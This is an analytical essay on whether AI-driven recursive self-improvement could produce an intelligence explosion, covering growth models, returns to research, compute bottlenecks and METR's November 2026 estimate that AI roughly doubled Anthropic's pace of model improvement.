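In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this isn't true of all faster-than-exponential growth. If the rate of improvement is *kA* × log *A*, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but *A* is finite at every date. If *A* starts at 2, its value is squared at regular intervals, rising to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on.

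The difference is how quickly the doublings get shorter. With *p* = 1.5, each one takes 71% as long as the last, so the total time is finite. With *kA* × log *A*, successive doublings take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These fractions also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum eventually passes any number. *A* would therefore not become infinite in any finite time.

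Ord describes a plausible way this equation could arise. If *A* is the number of automated researchers, each might contribute in proportion to log *A* because they learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, preferred the same form because it avoided infinity. But the equation is a special case, since duplicated effort or harder problems could easily make growth slower. Ord's stronger reason for expecting growth to accelerate but stay finite is that each cycle of self-improvement takes time.

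### Generation time

A differential equation assumes that each improvement starts helping with research at once. In practice, developers have to train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

In the growth equation with *p* = 2, *k* = 1 and *A* starting at 1, *A* reaches infinity after one year. If instead each generation takes a year and adds *A*² to *A*, then *A* is 2 after one year, and 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the following years. *A* grows very fast but is always finite, because only a limited number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

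A singularity is possible if the generations keep getting shorter. Ord proves that, when improvement comes in generations, *A* reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if:

1. the generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations, and
2. the improvements add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations fit before any date, so *A* is still finite then. If the improvements have a finite total, *A* never rises above some fixed level. If the generation times have a finite total and the improvements do not, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and *A* passes every level before that date.

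Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same threshold in earlier models of faster computers. If speed rises in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, the generation times are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which have no finite total. If speed rises with the square of the generation number, the times are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and all the generations together take only about 1.64 times as long as the first.

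If the time per generation shrinks too slowly, larger improvements can't produce a singularity. In one of Ord's examples, generation *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^A, but no singularity occurs. Another example has a singularity even though generation *n* adds only 1/*n* to *A*, because it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years. If *A* starts at 1, however, the first process reaches a 620-digit number in about two years. By then the second has reached only about 3, and its singularity is almost a century away. Whether growth ends in a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much will change within a few years.

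Li and colleagues similarly prove that any fixed delay between improving AI and using it in research, however short, removes the singularity from Jones's equation. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' values, *A* eventually grows to its square about every 6.4 months. The proof by Li and colleagues assumes that the delay applies to all the AI labour, so it doesn't cover a loop in which some improvements take effect instantly.

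### Solomonoff's example

Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, in which doublings of computing speed took two years, then one, then six months, closely resembles an older model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Solomonoff assumed that the amount of computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years when people do the research. Progress speeds up in proportion to the size of the computer science community, which includes machines of human ability. A constant budget buys more of these machines each year. His equations are

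dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c.

Here *c* is the size of the community, *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is the budget. Both *c* and *x* start at 1. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the original prices buys machines equal to the human community, and the model reaches infinity in about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the machines come from the later fall in prices.

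Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity either. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have broken down, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

Ord uses a simpler version that makes the generation time explicit. Its doubling times are the same as Yudkowsky's, each half as long as the last. The table compares Ord's version with one in which no doubling can take less than 0.25 years, perhaps because making and testing new chips takes at least that long.

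| Computing speed | Date reached, no minimum | Date reached, minimum of 0.25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 4 times | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| 8 times | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 |
| 16 times | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 |
| 32 times | Year 3.875 | Year 4 |
| 1,024 times | Year 3.996 | Year 5.25 |
| About a million times | Just before year 4 | Year 7.75 |
| Infinite | Year 4 | Never |

The two versions are identical until year 3.75. If there is no minimum doubling time, infinitely many more doublings occur in the next three months. With a minimum, computing speed rises 16-fold every year after that point. This is much faster than the roughly 1.4-fold a year during the first doubling, but it is ordinary exponential growth.

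This result assumes that each generation only doubles the speed. If faster researchers made a larger improvement each quarter, growth could keep accelerating, as in the example that added A² each year, but it still couldn't reach infinity.

### Phases and ceilings

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but better pretraining (the main stage of training) takes months, and a successor to the process that prints the most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to stop producing gains if the slower parts stay the same.

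If there is a minimum generation time and each generation improves *A* by a fixed percentage, an explosion would go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and *A* grows exponentially at the pace they can manage.
2. AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall, and the growth rate rises. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
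4. *A* approaches a ceiling and levels off.

A standard equation for the last two phases is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where *K* is the ceiling. If *K* is a million, the second term cancels only 0.1% of the growth when *A* is 1,000. It cancels half when *A* is 500,000 and all of it at a million. People who watched *A* rise from 1 to 1,000 would see almost no sign of the ceiling.

That ceiling may be lower than the highest intelligence physically possible. Even a perfect silicon chip might be far less efficient than some other kind of hardware, and the best possible neural network might make poor use of its computing power. Training data also leave out much that people know but never write down. The AI that starts the process might have weaknesses that stop the process early. An explosion that ended at a lower ceiling might not produce superintelligence at all. Its result would be much less impressive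 than the all-knowing or perfectly rational AI that, as Ord points out, discussions of intelligence explosions sometimes assume.

However, growth doesn't need to accelerate indefinitely to be dangerous. If AI made every step of research ten times as fast, the curve would keep its old shape, but a decade of progress would happen each year. Ord thinks that would leave companies and governments too little time to deal with many of the risks.

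### What past growth can show

Ord warns that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a coming singularity without strong assumptions about the growth function, because the answer depends on how AI would improve at levels it hasn't reached. If *p* were 1.5 until *A* reached 1,000 and 1 from then on, growth up to that point would look like the start of a singularity, but none would follow. If the two values were swapped, growth would be exponential until *A* reached 1,000 and then lead to a singularity.

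A rising growth rate doesn't guarantee that *A* will become infinite in a finite time either. If *A* grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would be about 310 times as large after a year, but it would remain finite at every later date.

Ord still thinks measurements are useful. Returns above 1 over some range are limited evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 are limited evidence against it. He would also look at whether the returns were rising or falling and how far generation times could shrink. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. The choice of units matters less here than in most comparisons of AI progress, because if *A* reaches infinity, so does its logarithm.

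Even an observer who knew the right equation might recognise the acceleration late. Li and colleagues imagine someone who knows the initial pace and sees every improvement as it arrives. This observer must distinguish steady exponential growth from one particular accelerating pattern, based on Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. If each improvement raises *A* by 1%, the observer needs to see 130 improvements, which take about 6.6 months on average and leave roughly ten months before the singularity. If each improvement doubles *A*, the observer needs to see nine, and by then fewer than two months remain on average. A real observer would do worse, because model releases and published papers are an incomplete record of the ideas behind them.

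The date would also be hard to predict. When improvements arrive at random and each doubles *A*, the model gives a 90% chance that the singularity comes between about 10 and 32 months from the start. Uncertainty about λ/β makes very long waits more likely, because growth just above the threshold accelerates very slowly. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a range of values that matches one published estimate. Among the cases where growth accelerates, half reach the singularity within about 17 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% more than ten.

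## Diminishing returns and limited compute

Whether a software explosion could happen depends largely on two quantities that nobody knows well. The first is the returns to research. If AI did all the research and needed chips only to run itself, returns above 1 would be enough for progress to accelerate. The second is how much automated researchers could achieve without more computing power for their experiments. Economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate both from past data.

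### Moore's law and the wider economy

Thorstad's figure for computer chips, an 18-fold rise in the research needed for each doubling, comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The figure implies high returns to research. An 18-fold rise over 43 years is about 7% a year, so research effort doubled roughly every ten years. The number of transistors doubled about every two years, or five times for each doubling of effort, so the returns to research were about 5. In a self-improvement loop, with better chips automatically supplying more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated even though each doubling took more research than the one before.

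For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies much lower returns, about 0.32 for total factor productivity, which is the part of economic output that more workers and equipment can't explain. Research effort therefore has to double about three times for productivity to double once. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but only chips had returns above the threshold.

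In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed the productivity data and got a similar figure, about 0.25, but they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. Productivity and research both rose fairly steadily from 1948 to 2014, so it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. It is even harder to separate duplicated effort from ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for this purpose, the 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations. They also cite critics who say that the Moore's law result depends on how one counts research.

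Newer evidence casts doubt on the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study in which Fort and co-authors examined more than four decades of data on American firms. The firms got at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, and were about as good at turning them into growth. However, the study relies partly on patents, and Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in the law can change patent counts.

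### Returns to research in software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated the returns for five kinds of software. They counted a program as more efficient if it needed less computing power to reach a given performance or, for reinforcement learning, less practice.

| Software | Period | Efficiency doubled about every | Returns to research | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish engine) | 2013–2024 | 1.5 years | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
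| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, used in planning | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Chess has by far the best data. The researchers converted Stockfish's gains in Elo rating into savings in computing power, treating about 99 points as equivalent to a doubling of computing power. They measured research by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day on proposed changes. The interval in the table follows from their standard error of 0.15. The estimate is below 1, but not by enough to rule out a true value above 1. It shows how progress responded to more testing, which may differ from how it responds to more thinking.

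Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency by the growth rate of its testing gives 2.4, nearly three times the more careful estimate. The figure of 5 for chips comes from the same kind of division, so it could also be far off.

For each of the other four, Erdil and colleagues had only one number for the total improvement, and they measured research by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. With so little data, the results depend heavily on their starting assumptions. The estimate for SAT solvers is the only one whose whole interval lies above 1, but its doubling time is very rough. It comes from combining another paper's claim that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

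None of the five is a language model, and Erdil and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. Other models of AI growth use the figures anyway. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses 1.25 as its default for software but allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in one of the numbers behind it. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also compare past growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. They ask what would happen if AI handled the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing new systems.

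Erdil and Besiroglu themselves don't find an intelligence explosion plausible. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Patel, Besiroglu compared the idea to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance that happened at the same time. This is a good reason to expect AI's effect on the economy to depend on much more than intelligence, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI research could accelerate inside a company.

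### Returns in current AI research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the returns for language models. According to a 2024 study they cite, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, so efficiency tripled. AI companies' staff and their chips for experiments also roughly tripled each year. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives returns of about 1, which is the threshold.

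That agreement is partly luck. Other studies that Cunningham and colleagues list estimate annual efficiency gains from 1.5-fold to 10-fold, though they don't all cover the same parts of training. If research inputs tripled each year, those figures would imply returns of about 0.4 and 2.1. The companies could narrow this range by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model since 2024.

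Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful about an explosion. According to Noahpinion, they show that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, although progress has sped up. They also estimate an economic model of the loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The second finding makes an explosion less likely, but returns can stay well above 1 even as ideas get harder to find, as happened with chips.

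The increase in computing power needed for further progress is harder to interpret, because it depends on the units used to measure capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, each extra point has taken about 17% more computing power than the one before. The computing power needed per point would therefore rise even if researchers found good ideas as easily as ever.

The size of an explosion would also depend on how quickly the returns fell. Suppose they started at 1.4 and dropped by 0.2 with each tenfold gain in efficiency. They would reach 1, the point at which acceleration stops, after a hundredfold gain, which is less than the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If they dropped by only 0.05 per tenfold gain, the acceleration would continue until efficiency had risen a hundred-million-fold. Nobody has measured how fast the returns would fall, so Davidson's central estimate that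 a software explosion would fit about three years of progress into one relies on assumptions of this kind.

### Labour and compute

The calculation so far has assumed that research needs only researchers, but AI researchers also need many chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of models it released.

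Suppose research output depends on labour *L* and computing power *C* as follows:

output = 1 / (0.5/*L* + 0.5/*C*).

With *L* and *C* both equal to 1, output is 1. If *C* stays at 1 while AI supplies unlimited labour, the first term in the brackets vanishes and output rises to at most 2. Economists call such inputs complements, because each is of little use without the other. If researchers could make up for missing experiments by thinking harder, labour and compute would be substitutes.

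The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the difference. It is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. In the formula above, σ is 0.5. The table shows research output for three values of σ, with computing power fixed at 1 and the two inputs equally important at the start.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
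| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what this means for an explosion, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the number of chips is fixed.

- **If σ is above 1,** the returns to research must be above 1, as before.
- **If σ is exactly 1,** the returns multiplied by labour's share of research must be above 1. If labour accounts for half, the returns must be above 2. In the software table, only SAT solvers have a central estimate that high.
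- **If σ is below 1,** growth becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

A σ below 1 would rule out a singularity, but not necessarily a large jump in research output, the size of which depends on how far below 1 σ is. With equal weights, unlimited labour raises research output at most 2-fold if σ is 0.5, 16-fold if it is 0.8 and 512-fold if it is 0.9. A company whose research output rose 512-fold might make a great deal of progress before a lack of chips stopped it.

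### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If computing power and researchers are close substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more computing power per employee, but if they are complements, the ratio should have changed little. The estimated σ was 2.58, which indicates that they are strong substitutes.

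Whitfill and Wu then changed how they measured research computing power, counting the experiments it could run at nearly the size of the leading models. An idea that works in a small model can fail in a big one, so a useful experiment in 2024 might have to be far larger than one in 2016. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding labour would not help without more experiments.

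The two estimates differ because one uses the price of a single calculation, which fell sharply, and the other uses the cost of a leading-edge experiment, which rose even relative to wages. In both cases, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. That growing share suggests that computing power can replace other inputs if its price fell, but that other inputs cannot replace it if its price rose.

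Better software doesn't remove the problem. It reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, but it also raises the quality of the leading models, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better at this than people are. That assumption could easily be wrong, since better researchers might be good at choosing and interpreting experiments carefully.

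The data can't decide between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the numbers behind them are guesses:

- **Staff.** The counts don't distinguish researchers from people in sales or operations.
- **Wages.** Where no accounts were available, the figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.
- **Computing power for research.** A news report put OpenAI's research spending on compute at a third of its training spending in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and every year.

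The last of these weakens the second estimate most. As they acknowledge, assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. The later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments implies a very different ratio, perhaps because it defines training more narrowly. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed the same every year, but nobody knows whether it did.

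The first estimate is based on better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed the result, and doing so reversed it. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

### An experiment that would help

Past spending is a poor guide to how much labour and computing power each contribute to AI progress, because other factors, such as an expected breakthrough, may lead a company to hire more people and rent more chips at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI agents in place of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers,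 twice the computing power, or both.

The survey would probably provide little evidence about σ. In the table above, doubling labour raises output by 33% if the inputs are complements and by 46% if they are substitutes, and few managers could estimate output precisely enough to tell the two apart. A hundredfold increase in labour would raise output 2-fold in the first case and 30-fold in the second, a difference managers could easily see. Only AI agents could supply that much extra labour at a reasonable cost. But current agents are weaker than human researchers at some tasks, so a small gain in output might be due to those weaknesses rather than a shortage of chips.

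The company would also have to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes. If extra labour helped as much with large models as with small ones, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would be more plausible. If it helped less and less as the models grew, compute would be a bottleneck at the frontier. Giving a team ten times as much labour and compute would show how much of the extra work was duplicated.

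### Other limits on the loop

Some improvements work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which ability equals *T* × (the smaller of *A* and *T*), where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 has no effect unless computing power also increases. They think a 2025 study shows conclusively that past progress favoured large models. But progress may have favoured them because companies were always planning larger models and had little reason to look for methods that suited small ones.

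AI may also make only some of the calculations in training more efficient, in which case the rest would limit the total gain, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts are already close to their maximum efficiency. If a piece of low-level code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to check and then stalls until it can help with the rest.

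Data could be another bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains that code and mathematics are the easy cases because an AI can write many problems, keep the answers that pass a check and train its successor on them. Business strategy and political advice are much harder to check automatically. A self-improvement loop might therefore produce systems that excel at improving algorithms but are much weaker elsewhere, which would fall short of superintelligence. However, a system that excels at AI research might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, and the other abilities could then follow.

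The number of chips wouldn't stay fixed in practice either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI earns money that pays for more. Their work builds on a 2026 paper by Davidson and three economists, which shows how such feedback loops combine. Sustaining acceleration takes a total strength of 1. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6, and loops through revenue and new chips added 0.5, the total would be 1.1, which is enough. The economic loops are slower, and shortages of electricity, money or public consent could limit them. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

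### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the whole software loop. Based on how the ECI has risen with computing power, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If returns to research are 1, that gain must raise research effort by at least 1% for the loop to sustain itself, so each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

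To estimate how much AI raises engineers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, but in a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

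The recent gain per point may be higher than the average. If productivity rose by a third over the first eight points and tripled over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 15% a point, roughly at the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Faster engineering also adds less than it seems to, because labour is only one input to research.

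Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". This assumes that current measurements are a fair guide and that improvements in AI face diminishing returns at every step. He also notes that on OpenAI's own research tasks, its models reached 80% success without human help only on work that takes people about 15 minutes.

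Much of the gap between the two results could come from the choice of productivity figure. On Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, the loop would have to become stronger, but by a factor of less than two. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over 16 ECI points, that is a gain of only about 2% to 4% per point. The loop would then have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

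One reply to Naam is that people still do many of the steps in today's loop, so its strength could rise sharply once AI can do them too. He answers that even fully autonomous research would face diminishing returns. That is true, but diminishing returns can still be above 1, so the disagreement depends on the estimates for software. Another reply, which Noahpinion quotes from Patel, is that AI research, like mathematics, has plenty of "low-hanging fruit" for a persistent machine that can connect ideas from many fields. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he may be doing the same, and that a conceptual breakthrough could change the result.

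A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress substantially. In models of this kind, if staff and chips keep growing steadily, a loop of strength *s* eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − *s*). Naam's range corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress 11% to 25% faster than with no loop. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a strength of about 0.6 and progress 2.5 times as fast. At a strength of 0.9, which is still below the threshold, progress would be ten times as fast.

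This also makes it hard to tell from outside whether a company has crossed the threshold, because more chips speed up progress too. METR reported in November 2026 that AI was probably accelerating progress at Anthropic. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, some critics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster.

A better indicator might be the share of their research budgets that companies spend on running AI. Older estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more AI workers. If so, AI labour would have to account for at least half of research spending, and perhaps all of it, for each point to raise research effort by 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.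 But it did not report the share itself, which could still be small if it started near zero.

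## How much AI already speeds up AI research

For most of 2026, the public evidence on this question came from AI companies, mainly as counts of code and surveys of staff. An outside study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI is the main reason. Outsiders can check only part of the argument, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

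### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered three recent models that Anthropic had not released, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

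The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. Other ways of calculating this gave different answers.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
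|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the result depends a good deal on the method. It also depends on a few recent models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. The newer internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

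The difference matters because a single jump might not happen again. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might have been a larger model than its predecessors, trained with an unusually large amount of compute. If so, progress would slow once compute returned to its normal trend. METR had access to Anthropic's compute data and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is strong evidence against that explanation, although METR could not show the figures.

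### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration could have causes other than AI, such as more researchers or a run of good ideas. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The last section's formula, 1/(1 − *s*), gives a loop strength of about 0.4 for a factor of 1.7. METR's lower and upper figures, 1.3 and 3, give strengths of about 0.2 and 0.7. All of these are below the threshold of 1.

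These strengths could easily be too low. The formula describes a loop that has had time to settle, but a model first used for research in September has had little time to affect its successors. The calculation also assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025.

At present, AI mostly assists people. Staff told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though they saw "signs of life". An intelligence explosion would probably need AI to take over much of that work.

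METR also looked for obstacles in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant one, and concluded that there is a real risk of still faster acceleration. But it was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

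The finding doesn't settle whether research labour can replace computing power, the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differed. METR rules out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but Anthropic could still have increased its compute for experiments more quickly than before, in which case part of the gain might come from the additional experiments. Saying that nothing blocks further progress is also a weaker claim than saying that nothing blocks further acceleration, because a company could keep improving its models for a year without the rate of improvement increasing.

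### Reasons to doubt the figure

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report. It cut key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up too.

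The second reason has some force, since a list of what speeds up AI research would be useful to anyone doing it. But the arrangement also let a company weeks from selling shares to the public decide which evidence the public would see. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that readers got the verdict without the evidence. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. It also says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have produced agreement, but it would have let other researchers debate those interpretations.

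METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic refused a few requests for data and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). According to Brinsa, a private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. "Less than twice as fast" correctly describes 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a lower figure. METR said that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to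 KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main study. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed-up "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy.

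The measurement would have weaknesses even if Anthropic had published everything:

- **The tasks are well specified.** METR limits its conclusion to these, because the benchmarks leave out much of the work in which the goal is unclear.
- **The earlier pace may have been unusually slow.** If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was a quarter slower than normal, the true acceleration is about 1.4 times instead of 1.9.
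- **The benchmarks are running out of room.** Models now get most questions right on many of the tests behind the index.

Other errors could make 1.9 too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and evidence that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Team members disagreed, though most settled on about 2.

That was more than many specialists had expected. According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People are more persuasive when they change their minds than when they confirm their own predictions, and this is one of the few reasons outsiders have to give weight to evidence they can't see.

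### Why the public index looked steady

Epoch's own index, the ECI, shows no such doubling. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it tested, including the ECI. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. On the ECI, the faster pace began around April 2024, close to the start of METR's baseline period, so METR was measuring a second acceleration on top of that one.

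Several differences between the two indexes help explain why only Anthropic's shows a speed-up. The public ECI trend follows the best released model from any company, whereas METR followed one company. Suppose the best score rises by 15 points a year, and a company five points behind speeds up from 10 points a year to 19. It gains four points a year on the best score, so it takes 15 months to catch up. During those months the company is improving nearly twice as fast as before, but the best score still rises at the same rate.

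Epoch also can't include models that nobody outside a company has seen. Anthropic's three newest models were missing from the public record, and adding unreleased models raised the estimate for Anthropic from 1.7 to 1.9. If other companies are also holding back models, the public trend lags behind the true frontier, and the gap grows as progress accelerates.

The indexes also use different tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear explanation of the gap between the indexes. His best guess was that Anthropic's contains more programming and multi-step computer work, while Epoch's depends more on hard mathematics at the top end. AI progress could then be accelerating more in programming than in other areas. Todd would give Anthropic's index more weight because he thinks programming matters more for starting a feedback loop. That seems right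 for predicting the loop, but superintelligence requires progress in nearly every domain, so a broader index is the better guide to when it might arrive.

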